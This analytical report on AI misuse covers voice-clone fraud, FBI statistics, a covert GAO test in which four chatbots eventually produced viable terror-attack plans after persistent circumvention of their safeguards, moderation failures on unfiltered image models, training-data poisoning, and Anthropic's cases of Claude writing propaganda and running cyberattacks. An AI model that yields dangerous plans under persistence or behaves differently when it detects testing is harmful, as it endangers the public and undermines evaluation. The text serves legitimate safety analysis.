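A request for payment can read the same whether an honest clerk or a thief sends it, which limits trained refusals as much as it limits filters. A chatbot that refuses to write such emails denies the clerk a useful service without stopping the thief, who writes the email himself, but one that agrees will sometimes help with a fraud it cannot recognise. Training on more examples does not solve this, because nothing in the text separates the two cases. A model can refuse when users reveal their plans, but careful criminals leave those out or divide the job into harmless pieces.

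Developers can prohibit child sexual abuse material (CSAM) altogether, but a ban on voice cloning would also block people who clone their own voices to narrate audiobooks or to keep speaking after an illness. Developers cannot tell from a recording alone whether the person whose voice was cloned agreed to it, or whether the listener knows the voice is artificial, so they have to find out about consent and purpose in some other way.

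### What developers, banks and telephone companies can check

A voice-cloning company can check consent before it makes the clone. For example, it might require the speaker to read a new sentence aloud and then compare that recording with the uploaded sample. That would make it harder to clone an executive's voice from a conference video. No effective check stopped the fake Joe Biden robocalls of January 2024. Barrington and colleagues recount that a magician made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs, which offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. Companies can also keep records linking each clone to a paying customer, or add an inaudible watermark that other software can detect.

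Fraudsters can avoid all these checks by using a different tool. Müller and Choong found that listeners identified 61% of fakes from commercial services and 66% of those from the type of speech model that dominates open-source releases. Someone who switches to a free model on a home computer therefore gives up little realism. Consent checks would still deter people who lack the skill or patience to switch.

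Banks can look for signs of fraud without knowing whether a voice is real. They can check whether the customer has paid this account before, whether the amount is unusual, and whether other customers have reported the recipient. A bank or an employer could question 15 large transfers to five accounts within a week, however convincing the video call was. An employer can also require a second person to approve large payments, or have staff call the executive back on a known number. These measures delay some genuine payments, and a victim may insist that a fraudulent payment is genuine. They also offer less protection once money has moved into cryptocurrency.

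Telephone companies can check whether a caller is entitled to use the number displayed and can block numbers that place suspicious volumes of calls. Regulators can punish companies for carrying fraudulent traffic, as they did when they fined Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting the Biden calls. But verifying a number does not show whether the caller's voice is fake, and the Arup fraudsters used WhatsApp, email and video calls, which telephone companies cannot screen in this way.

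Detecting a cloned voice during a call is much harder than detecting one in a recording. Raza identifies three unsolved problems: deciding within seconds, coping with the distortion of telephone audio, and establishing whether the voice belongs to the person the caller claims to be. Raza's survey includes 111 detection papers that dealt with audio, but almost all of them tested recordings rather than live calls.

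False alarms would be a problem even for a good detector. Müller and Choong's software was right about 94.5% of the time. Suppose it were equally accurate on real and fake voices, and one call in 10,000 used a clone to commit fraud (an invented rate). Out of a million calls, it would flag about 95 of the 100 fraudulent ones and about 55,000 innocent ones. Fewer than one warning in 500 would be correct, and most people would soon ignore the warnings. A bank could do better by checking voices only when a customer is about to make an unusual payment, because fraud is much more common in those cases.

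### What the FBI counts as AI-related

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. It labelled 22,364 of them, about 2%, as AI-related. Reported losses in those complaints were $893 million, about 4% of the total. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the AI-related losses.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses labelled AI-related | AI-related share |
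|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support fraud | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

Business email compromise is the FBI's term for scams like the one at Arup, in which criminals use hacked or faked business communications to redirect payments. Calls that imitate a relative in distress accounted for just over $5 million of the AI-related losses.

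The AI label is very broad, applying to any complaint that "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". It would cover a victim deceived by a cloned voice, but also someone who lost money on a fake investment advertised as an AI trading program, even if the fraudster used no AI. The label covers every kind of crime, including 1,764 complaints of extortion. It also depends on what victims noticed. Someone who spent months messaging a chatbot they thought was a person would have no reason to mention AI.

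The $893 million could therefore be higher or lower than the actual losses from AI-assisted fraud. The FBI believes that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI was involved, which makes an undercount more likely. The entries in the breakdown by type add up to about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, well short of the totals, and the FBI does not explain the difference.

AI-related complaints involved average losses of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This gap overstates any effect of AI on the size of losses, because investment fraud, which involves large losses with or without AI, makes up a much larger share of the AI-related complaints. Within investment fraud, the average loss was about $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $118,000 for all complaints.

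### Is AI driving the growth of fraud?

Reported losses were growing quickly before most people had used a chatbot. They rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, an average of about 57% a year, which shows that fraud can grow very fast for reasons other than AI. From 2022 to 2025 losses doubled again, but average growth slowed to about 27% a year. The slowdown does not rule out an effect from AI, because losses might have grown even more slowly without it.

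Losses increased by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. The $893 million in AI-related losses would explain about a fifth of that increase if all of it were new and none would have occurred without AI. Both assumptions are generous. The FBI did not label losses as AI-related before 2025, so its figures don't show how much of the $893 million was new, and many of the same criminals would have tried something else without AI. AI could explain the whole increase only if the true figure were nearly five times the labelled one. That is possible if most victims failed to notice AI, but the complaints aren't enough to establish it.

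Some expensive frauds rely on very old methods, such as sending couriers to collect gold or cash from victims. The FBI received about 725 complaints about these scams in 2025. The losses came to $312 million, more than a third of the AI-related total.

Underreporting makes every total too low, but it does not by itself make AI's share larger. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports the Consumer Federation of America's estimates that true losses in 2025 were $148.2 billion overall and $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both are about 7.1 times the FBI's figures, so the federation appears to have multiplied those figures by the same number rather than measuring AI fraud separately. AI's share therefore remains about 4%. It would be higher only if victims of AI-assisted fraud were less likely than other victims to complain or to mention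 AI. The FBI's total for everything it labels AI-related is below $1 billion, although Raza writes that the FBI has documented losses "in the billions" from fraud using synthetic media.

AI has probably made many frauds cheaper to run and some more convincing, and it may account for a growing share of losses, but the available figures do not show that it is the main reason fraud has grown. Claims of very rapid growth often depend on what is counted. In June 2024, a legislator quoted in the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9* cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city within a year. The security chief counted three deepfake video scams since the previous year.

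## Tests of safeguards in leading AI products

Asking for help to plan a terrorist attack is a better test of a chatbot's safeguards than asking for help with fraud. The companies behind the leading chatbots all try to block help with terrorism, whereas a chatbot has no obvious reason to refuse to write a polite email about a payment. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, secretly asked four leading chatbots for help planning an attack. All four blocked some of the requests but eventually provided information that GAO judged good enough to plan one.

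### GAO's covert test

Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and damage the economy. GAO usually reviews the government's own work, so testing private products was a departure, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

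GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two scenarios that investigators chose after talking to experts. One was a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other was an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The investigators picked the four most-used platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. They labelled the results A to D without publishing which letter belonged to which product, so readers can't use the results to rank the companies. Because each product was tested on only one scenario, the tests also don't show how a product that helped with one would have handled the other.

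In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), a commentary on the full report, the technology executive Markus Brinsa describes the set-up in more detail. The investigators opened individual accounts and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They planned to stop when a product gave them potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. Their prepared prompts, which came from published research, failed on all four products, but they kept trying and got a usable plan from each in under 12 hours. GAO described the methods it used to get around the safeguards as common and did not publish them.

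GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Brinsa writes that the experts included a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. Investigators also visited suggested locations and looked into whether buying the suggested materials would trigger reporting rules. They built nothing, and could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints. GAO used "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out a plan made with the information, which is a lower bar than a successful attack.

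*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the site visits also revealed mistakes in the output about the locations. These mistakes offer little protection, because an attacker could find them by visiting too, but they suggest that someone who trusted the output without checking it would have run into trouble.

Every product's safeguards responded at some point, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account, but some of these responses came too late. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the investigators' account only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. A late suspension could still prevent an attack if the company alerted the police while the attacker was preparing, but the attacker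 would still have the information.

### What one test per product can establish

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that GAO tested each product once. One usable plan proves that a product can fail in this way but is weak evidence of how often it does. A product that produced such a plan in only 5% of tests could still have done so in GAO's single test.

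The four results are more informative together. If every product had the same chance p of giving up a plan, the chance of four successes in four tests would be

p⁴

This falls below 5% when p is less than about 0.47, so a success rate well under half would make GAO's result unlikely. If the products have different rates, the limit applies to their average, so one product could still be much safer than the others.

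Even that average comes from investigators who were prepared to spend 24 working hours on the task. GAO did not estimate how many real users would persist after the first few refusals. Many people who ask out of curiosity or anger would probably give up, but someone who has already decided to kill people might keep trying.

### The companies' replies

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the test. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. Anthropic, which makes Claude, accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's findings and disputed the comparison between models. It added that it designs its safeguards on the assumption that someone can defeat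 any single one.

These replies are believable, since companies update their products often, but repeating the test would give stronger evidence than a promise of improvement. GAO's anonymous labels also prevent outsiders from checking whether a particular company has fixed a specific failure.

OpenAI gave the most specific defence. According to Brinsa, it reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and judged that three, or just under 1%, fell short of its current policy. FedScoop reports a similar account from a company that GAO's Kevin Walsh did not name. The company said that of more than 300 prompts, about a third drew harmless answers, a third drew refusals and a third drew redirections towards something less harmful.

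GAO got its plan even though the failure rate was under 1%. The three bad responses may have contained the most dangerous information, in which case OpenAI needs to refuse more reliably. Or the plan may have come largely from responses that were each acceptable alone, in which case grading them one at a time misses the problem and the company needs to judge the conversation as a whole. Brinsa favours the second explanation, though the published figures do not settle the question. Either way, a low rate of bad responses is a poor measure of how often the safeguards stop a determined user.

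### Obtaining information and gaining uplift

In the online summary of *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO acknowledges that the information was not new. GAO says the chatbots added speed by assembling it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. This is a claim about uplift, which GAO's test did not measure.

A person can obtain dangerous information from AI and gain no uplift, if they could have done as much without it. For a task that people either complete or fail, uplift is

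U = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

To measure the uplift from a chatbot, researchers could recruit people with similar skills, give all of them a search engine and a library, and also give the chatbot to a randomly chosen half. Experts would judge the results without knowing who had used the chatbot. Suppose each group had 100 people, and 30 produced a viable plan with the chatbot, compared with 25 without it. The uplift would be five percentage points, even though all 30 had obtained dangerous help from AI.

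GAO had no comparison group writing the same plans from manuals and search results, so "weeks or months" is an estimate. In the British test of help with fraud, experts at least judged how far each answer went beyond an ordinary web search.

The estimate may well be right, and speed matters because someone who would lose interest after two weeks of reading might not lose interest in an evening. GAO also argues that AI fills gaps in the knowledge of less-skilled people, who have the most to gain. But its investigators were professionals posing as novices, and they could ask a bomb squad commander whether an answer was correct. A real novice might have followed a wrong answer or given up, while an attacker with military training might have needed no help.

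ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. It also reports that Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. The shootings are good evidence that some violent people turn to AI, but they don't show whether those people would have acted, or done as much harm, without it.

### Image models without their filters

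GAO tested finished products with all their safeguards in place, so it is hard to tell how much each safeguard contributed. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) tested models and moderation tools separately. They switched off the external filters on five open-weight image models, recorded what the models generated, and then ran the images through three moderation tools. Their results provide little evidence about the image generators in ChatGPT or Gemini, which people cannot download and run without the company's filters.

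The researchers started with captions from real news photographs and had an open-weight language model rewrite each one as a request for a harmful picture in one of five categories. They chose the most compliant of the five language models they compared, and an abuser could do the same. Another of the five, Phi-4, appeared to refuse most of the time.

Eight people then rated a sample of 1,500 pictures, with at least four ratings for each. The sample contained 250 pictures for each harmful category and 250 made from the original captions, which were almost all harmless. The first column of figures below includes pictures that the raters considered only mildly harmful, and the second excludes them. The last three columns give each tool's recall, the share of harmful pictures of each kind that it flagged.

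| Type of request | Harmful pictures | Moderate or extreme only | OpenAI's tool caught | Amazon's tool caught | Google's tool caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 89.2% | 85.2% | 68.6% | 63.4% | 37.2% |
| Sexual content | 47.6% | 38.4% | 30.4% | 70.7% | 20.1% |
| Hate speech | 46.0% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 6.8% | 56.0% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 43.6% | 32.0% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Self-harm | 34.5% | 22.9% | 14.9% | 64.9% | 58.5% |

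A tool that flagged every picture would have perfect recall, so precision, the share of flagged pictures that really are harmful, also matters. OpenAI's tool flagged pictures as sexual with about 98% precision but missed about 70% of the sexual pictures in the sample. Google's ShieldGemma caught more than half of the self-harm pictures, but only about 9% of its self-harm flags were correct.

Some of these misses depend on the threshold for flagging a picture. Each tool gives a picture a score, and the researchers counted anything above 0.5 as flagged. Given one sexual picture and one innocent one, OpenAI's tool scored the sexual one higher about 92% of the time. A platform could therefore catch more sexual pictures by lowering the threshold, but it would also get more false alarms. Lowering the threshold would not help with stereotypes, where all three tools ranked pictures no better than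 chance. That comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma, because neither has a category for stereotypes or hate speech.

Multiplying the failure rates of the two stages gives a rough estimate of how well they work together. Out of 100 sexual requests, about 48 produced a harmful picture. If each tool did as well on those pictures as on the whole sample, Amazon's would let about 14 of them through and OpenAI's about 33. Amazon's tool would therefore remove most of the harmful pictures, but a user with a 14% chance of getting one on each request would usually succeed within ten tries.

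It is less clear which models were worst. Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude that the two models retrained by online communities were particularly prone to sexual content, and OpenAI's tool flagged those two most often. But the human raters found the highest rate, 66%, in FLUX.1-dev, a standard model. They saw only 50 pictures per model in each category, so that figure could easily be off by 13 percentage points. OpenAI's tool checked many more pictures but missed most of the sexual ones.

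Many of the harmful pictures did not look realistic. Raters judged 30.9% of FLUX.1-dev's harmful pictures clearly realistic, compared with 63.3% of its safe ones. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, they judged only 1.7% of the harmful pictures clearly realistic. This lack of realism limits the pictures' use as fake evidence, but it matters less when the aim is to humiliate or threaten someone.

### Are safeguards getting harder to pass?

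Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update found modest progress against prompt injection, an attack that uses specially written inputs to get around a model's safeguards. In companies' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, the success rate within ten attempts fell to the rate of about 50% mentioned earlier. Prompt injection often involves inserting instructions into material that a model reads while working for someone else, so the trend may not hold exactly for a user who asks a chatbot for something forbidden.

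They also cite some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming easier relative to building them. Their main example is a finding that 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can be enough to plant a hidden weakness. This kind of attack is a serious problem for developers, but it requires tampering with the model before release, which GAO's investigators did not do.

Evidence from 2026 is thinner. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues record that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Adding these safeguards does not establish how well they work. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, which makes pre-release test results less reliable. Covert tests like GAO's partly avoid this problem, since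 the investigators used public products through ordinary accounts.

The best sign of progress in GAO's test is probably that its prepared prompts failed. Those prompts came from published research, which developers can also read and use to train their models. Companies also get private help. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave government researchers access to their models, and the researchers found weaknesses the companies had not known about. When a company fixes a weakness, the fix stops everyone who relied on it.

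However, a persistent user can also try new attacks and needs only one that works. Trained refusals and filters may both miss it because, as GAO noted in an earlier briefing, generative AI cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones. Account monitoring has a better chance of catching what they miss.

Safeguards can become much more effective against most users but hardly more effective against the most persistent few. Imagine 1,000 people who ask a chatbot for something dangerous. Of these, 900 give up after one refusal, 90 give up after ten, and the last 10 continue for hours. A company that makes each attempt much less likely to succeed might stop nearly all of the first 990 and still fail against most of the last 10. This would prevent most of the harm from sexual deepfakes, because so many of the people who make them are casual users. It would prevent much less of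 the harm from terrorist attacks, because the last 10 probably include the people most likely to carry one out.

Those 10 can also switch to open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues estimated in 2025 that these trailed the leading closed models by less than a year and that the gap was shrinking. Even a safeguard that never failed on a leading product might therefore keep a new ability from determined users for only months.

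## Influence campaigns and AI-made misinformation

A propagandist mostly needs articles, translations and social media posts, which chatbots write for honest customers every day, whereas someone planning an attack needs information that chatbot developers try to withhold. Refusals therefore stop little propaganda, and AI companies rely more on monitoring what accounts do over time. They look for influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion by deception, usually while hiding who is responsible.

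### Anthropic's cases from its own service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted on Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven areas of harm: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Only one operation, a distillation case, involved the company's most capable models.

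Anthropic assesses uplift by how much AI added to an operation's speed, scale and depth. For example, a campaign might publish sooner, cover more countries, or research each target more thoroughly. Investigators judge this from real operations, with no comparison group doing the same work without AI. Anthropic also chose its most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. The cases are good evidence of what some people have done with Claude, but they don't show how common such misuse is or whether it is more common on Claude than on rival products.

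In many of the cyber cases, Claude carried out much of the attack itself. A lone French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media, and broke into at least 14. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one stolen developer credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian espionage group had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from the stolen data. The hacktivist used only stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from the paying customers who owned them, which made account enforcement less effective. Unlike these attacks, propaganda has no effect until someone reads it.

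### Seventy news sites with few readers

Anthropic traced one influence operation to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. In mid-2025, the operators registered the domains for about 70 fake news sites within ten weeks and gave each site a matching account on X. More than 250 other fake accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, promoted the sites' articles. Because the network supported different political sides in different places, Anthropic concluded that the agency was selling influence to clients. Anthropic could not identify the clients and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

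Claude wrote the articles from prompts that specified the format, length and number of links, so that the operators' software could publish them in bulk. Some were invented, and others were real journalists' stories that Claude had rewritten with a political slant. The operators sometimes had it rewrite the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. They chose the countries and the political angles, and signed the articles with the names of nonexistent reporters.

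The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site. Anthropic found little engagement from real readers and no evidence that the content had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. It put the operation in Category Two of the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One covers content confined to a single community on a single platform, and higher categories cover wider public exposure.

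Anthropic says it disrupted the operation before it could build an audience, but that is probably only part of why it didn't build one. The operators created most of their fake accounts in June and July 2025, and the report covers operations disrupted from December onwards, so the network seems to have had at least four months to find readers.

Automation lowered the cost of producing the articles, but it also made the network easier to recognise. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes. The sites also shared hosting, which let investigators connect them to one operator. Anthropic says the network focused heavily on Congo, although the 318 articles it counted on the subject are less than 4% of the network's output.

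### A radio station in Bangui

In the operation with the highest reach rating, a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce material for the operation's existing radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. The research project All Eyes on Wagner had reported that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic linked the operator to a Wagner influence branch that it believes came under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service in late 2023.

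The operator supplied topics and talking points, mostly favourable to Russia and hostile to France, and Claude turned them into scripts, briefings and posts. The operator also told Claude to avoid formatting that would make the text look AI-generated. Claude also helped manage the station. It drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and it recommended which staff to keep or dismiss based on scores for their articles. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the operator gave the weighting a neutral name and kept using it.

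In one request, the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants, aiming to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. The refusal may have mattered a great deal to the people who would have been named, but the propaganda continued without interruption.

The station broadcast the operation's content every day, and Telegram channels and local news outlets spread it further. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four but did not estimate how many people listened. Its investigation began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner. Closing the account took a writing tool away from the station, but it had operated for years before such tools were available.

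Anthropic's nine influence cases varied widely in what the operators used Claude to make.

| Operation | What Claude helped to make | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, staff contracts | Four |
| Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, posts in several languages | Three |
| Fake news favouring Bangladesh's Awami League | Headlines, false stories, prompts for image generators | Three |
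| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Briefings, profiles of politicians, testimony for the United Nations | Three |
| LKM Company's news sites | Articles | Two |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Voter targeting, software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| Network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Posts, conversations in a real activist's name | Two |
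| Political posts in Kenya | Tweets in batches of 50 | One |
| Russian state media staff | Articles, captions, broadcast scripts | None given |

The categories describe where content appeared more than how many people saw it. The Bangladeshi operation was in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. One person ran that operation through 29 Claude accounts, so banning a single account would have done little to stop it. Anthropic learned of the Kenyan case only because OpenAI had seen signs of the same activity returning to its own platform and warned Anthropic.

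### What fact-checkers find after publication

Anthropic can no longer see an operation once its content leaves Claude. Fact-checkers see material that has already spread, usually without knowing which model made it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, suspected that AI was involved in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025, according to its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025). By October 2026, AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026).

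It is hard to draw a trend from these figures. Full Fact published just over 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025, an average of about 63 a month, so 27 would be more than two-fifths of an average month's output. Either October 2025 was unusual, or "suspected AI involvement" covers more than "AI-generated false content". Fact-checkers also choose what to check, partly by how far a claim has spread and how much harm it might do, so a quarter of Full Fact's checks does not mean a quarter of the false claims in Britain.

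Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a joint study with the University of Westminster, examined how much of this material could cause harm. The researchers collected 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026 and drew tens of millions of views in total. The pieces included videos, audio, manipulated images and false statements by chatbots, so the dataset contains some malfunctions as well as deliberate deception. The researchers describe it as a snapshot rather than an exhaustive sample.

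They classified each item with a model developed by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, a visiting researcher at the university. CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* sets out the model's three questions. The assessor first asks whether someone who believed the claim would be substantially misinformed. If so, the assessor asks whether enough people believe it to cause a particular consequence, and then whether those people have the means and motivation to act on it.

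The number of people who must believe a false claim before it causes harm depends on the type of harm. Suppose a video falsely announces that the government will seize savings above £5,000, a claim that also appears in GB News' *King Charles falsely shown discussing ‘political instability’ in AI fake videos*. One frightened saver who withdraws everything could suffer a loss, but a run on a bank would require thousands. The video could therefore count as harmful when measured by individual losses but not by bank runs, and its classification could change as it spread.

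Of the 112 items, 94 (84%) were substantially false or misleading, and the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. The researchers judged that 46 (41%) had substantial potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, or had already done so, while the other 66 had little or none. The possible harms included financial loss, damage to health, abuse, vigilante violence and gradual changes in political attitudes. Of the 58 potential outcomes, 39 concerned a large part or all of society.

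The 41% figure is a forecast because the researchers mostly assessed what could happen, not what did. Gradual effects on attitudes are particularly hard to verify. According to CAMRI, independent evaluators in a 2024 trial of the model by Full Fact and two other fact-checking organisations found it difficult to apply accurately and consistently. The study also lacks a matched set of false claims made without AI. If 41% of those had similar potential for harm, AI would be increasing the amount of harmful misinformation without making the average item more harmful.

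### Whether production or distribution limits propaganda

Propagandists could write convincing lies long before chatbots existed, but they struggled to get people's attention. If attention is the main constraint, making lies easier to write should make little difference. Anthropic's cases offer considerable support for this view. Most of the content it found drew little or no genuine engagement, and the widest reach came through state media outlets that already had audiences. Martin Innes, a Cardiff University researcher quoted in The Independent's *Revealed*, observes that fakes now take little effort to make but still have to compete for views in a crowded environment.

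Posting in volume may win attention by luck, just as repeated tries can get someone past a chatbot's refusals, but LKM's results show how small the chance per post can be. If none of its 8,913 articles spread widely, the 95% upper confidence limit on each article's chance of doing so is about one in 3,000. This calculation assumes that every article had the same independent chance. That may overstate how many separate chances LKM had, because readers or platforms that recognised one fake site might have ignored the rest.

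Other producers of cheap content have found an audience. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, identified an apparent network of TikTok accounts that posed as British news brands and announced government rules that did not exist. The network grew from 29 accounts in June 2025 to 73 in October and had posted 6,042 videos since May. Its accounts had nearly a million followers combined, though some people may have followed several. In the first eight days of December, they posted 197 videos and received 943,000 views, an average of about 4,800 per video. According to GB News, Full Fact counted more than 8.4 million views and at least 163,000 shares for similar videos from four Facebook pages and four TikTok accounts.

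The platform probably explains much of the difference. LKM's invented newspapers had to attract visitors to unfamiliar websites, whereas TikTok's recommendation system can show a video to people who have never heard of the account. The subject may have helped too, since a supposed rule about pensions or parking concerns viewers directly. The TikTok network's success is consistent with attention being the scarce resource, but it also shows that some platforms give newcomers attention for free, where cheap production matters much more.

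Production costs also determine which fakes are worth making for money. A video is profitable if

v × r > c

where v is the number of views, r is the income per view and c is the cost of making it. Suppose a video gets 4,800 views and earns 50 cents per thousand, or $2.40. It would lose money if an editor charged $20 to make it, but it would make a profit if AI cut the cost to ten cents. (These prices are invented.) AI can therefore increase the supply of misinformation without increasing the audience for any one item.

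Many of these producers do seem to be motivated by money. NewsGuard could not identify who ran the TikTok network but thought it was financially motivated. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, studied the aftermath of the 2024 Southport murders and concluded that AI-generated misinformation, funded by online advertising, had helped to spread divisive falsehoods. The institute recommended cutting off the advertising income, which would reduce r and make many of these fakes unprofitable whichever model the producers used.

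Propagandists use fake accounts to try to create the attention their content lacks. The platform aimed at Malaysia managed about 1,000 accounts on X and made each one behave like an ordinary user for a while before using it. Customers could set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. The platform's dashboards recorded millions of views, but Anthropic could not verify them, and a seller of fake engagement has reason to exaggerate. Artificial views don't persuade anyone directly, but they could make an opinion look popular or lead a recommendation system to show it to real people.

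Some operations need only a small audience. The network linked to the exiled Iranian opposition had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. In one of the surveillance cases, someone who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic used Claude to approach potential informants in Syria in the local dialect. Before AI, each conversation would have required a skilled speaker. Lower production costs could matter a great deal here, and a low rating for public reach would not capture the harm. Anthropic's evidence on results is incomplete, though. It mentions ghost-written testimony delivered at the United Nations in its summary of trends, but says in the relevant case study that it could not confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

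The evidence that fakes persuade people is much weaker than the evidence that people see them. The fact-checkers took the millions of views and shares as a sign that many people believed the fake announcements, but people also share things to mock them or to ask whether they are true. When Full Fact examined invented stories about British politicians, many commenters had recognized them as fake. To show that a fake persuaded people, researchers would need to compare the later beliefs of people who saw it with those of similar people who did not.

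In a YouGov survey for Full Fact, 80% of people were concerned about political misinformation and only 3% said it was very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026). Newswav's *UK democracy under ‘immense strain’* reported the 3% figure in its headline as the share of voters "able to tell". But the survey measured people's confidence, not their ability, and someone who finds the task difficult may still get it right.

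### Did researchers prepare for the wrong deepfakes?

Raza's position paper *The Deepfakes We Missed* argues that researchers spent years preparing for fake videos of public figures that would swing elections or destroy trust in recordings. The harm came instead through intimate imagery made by victims' peers and through voice fraud. She concludes that researchers should shift their effort to detecting cloned voices during calls, protecting victims of intimate fakes, and limiting the spread of fakes through private messages.

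Raza attributes the mismatch partly to benchmarks, the shared test sets researchers use to compare detectors. Of 13 widely cited benchmarks, ten cover the faces of public figures, three include audio, and none covers live calls or intimate imagery made by peers. Researchers can quickly publish comparable scores using an existing benchmark, but those who study scam calls must first build a test and defend it. Collections of intimate images are also hard to share ethically. Political fakes get more press coverage per incident, which influences what funders ask for.

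Her evidence that most detection papers deal with public figures is fairly strong. She sorted the papers by keyword rules and did not check a separate sample by hand, but she counted ties against her argument, and public figures remained the largest category even when she assumed that every doubtful paper was misclassified.

It is less clear that all this work was misdirected, because a detector developed on politicians' faces might also recognise a fake of a classmate. Raza answers that detectors often do much worse on a new dataset even within the public-figure category, and that she found almost no evidence that they work across categories. That is a good reason to test them on other kinds of fakes, but a lack of tests doesn't show that they would fail. The original face-swap videos of 2017, which gave deepfakes their name, mostly put celebrities into pornography, so the field began with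 intimate imagery, although its victims were famous.

The evidence on harm has a larger gap, because Raza's main comparison includes no count of political deepfakes. She compares the number of papers about public figures with the numbers of AI-made child abuse videos and FBI complaints involving synthetic media. The videos and complaints both rose steeply, but those increases cannot show that political fakes were rarer or grew more slowly. The child abuse videos are also a poor measure of the images teenagers make of classmates, since many offenders who make such material are adults on the dark web.

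Raza also holds political fakes to a stricter standard than intimate ones. She counts an intimate fake as harmful because it has a victim, but counts a political video against her thesis only if it decided an election. Few political fakes could meet that standard, because researchers can rarely isolate one video's effect on millions of votes. In the Google and Carnegie Mellon tallies, manipulating opinion was the most common goal of misuse and political manipulation the second most common harm. But those tallies came largely from press reports, and Raza argues that the press pays disproportionate attention to politics.

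The 2024 elections support her narrower claim. She found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding an election in the United States, India, Indonesia, Britain or the European Union. Her claim excludes audio, such as a fake recording of the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka that circulated just before his country's 2023 election. Excluding audio is reasonable when assessing whether video detectors were the right preparation, but it would be misleading when judging political deepfakes as a whole. Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* (2024) reports the Alan Turing Institute's finding that AI content amplified conspiracy theories that year, a more diffuse harm than a changed result.

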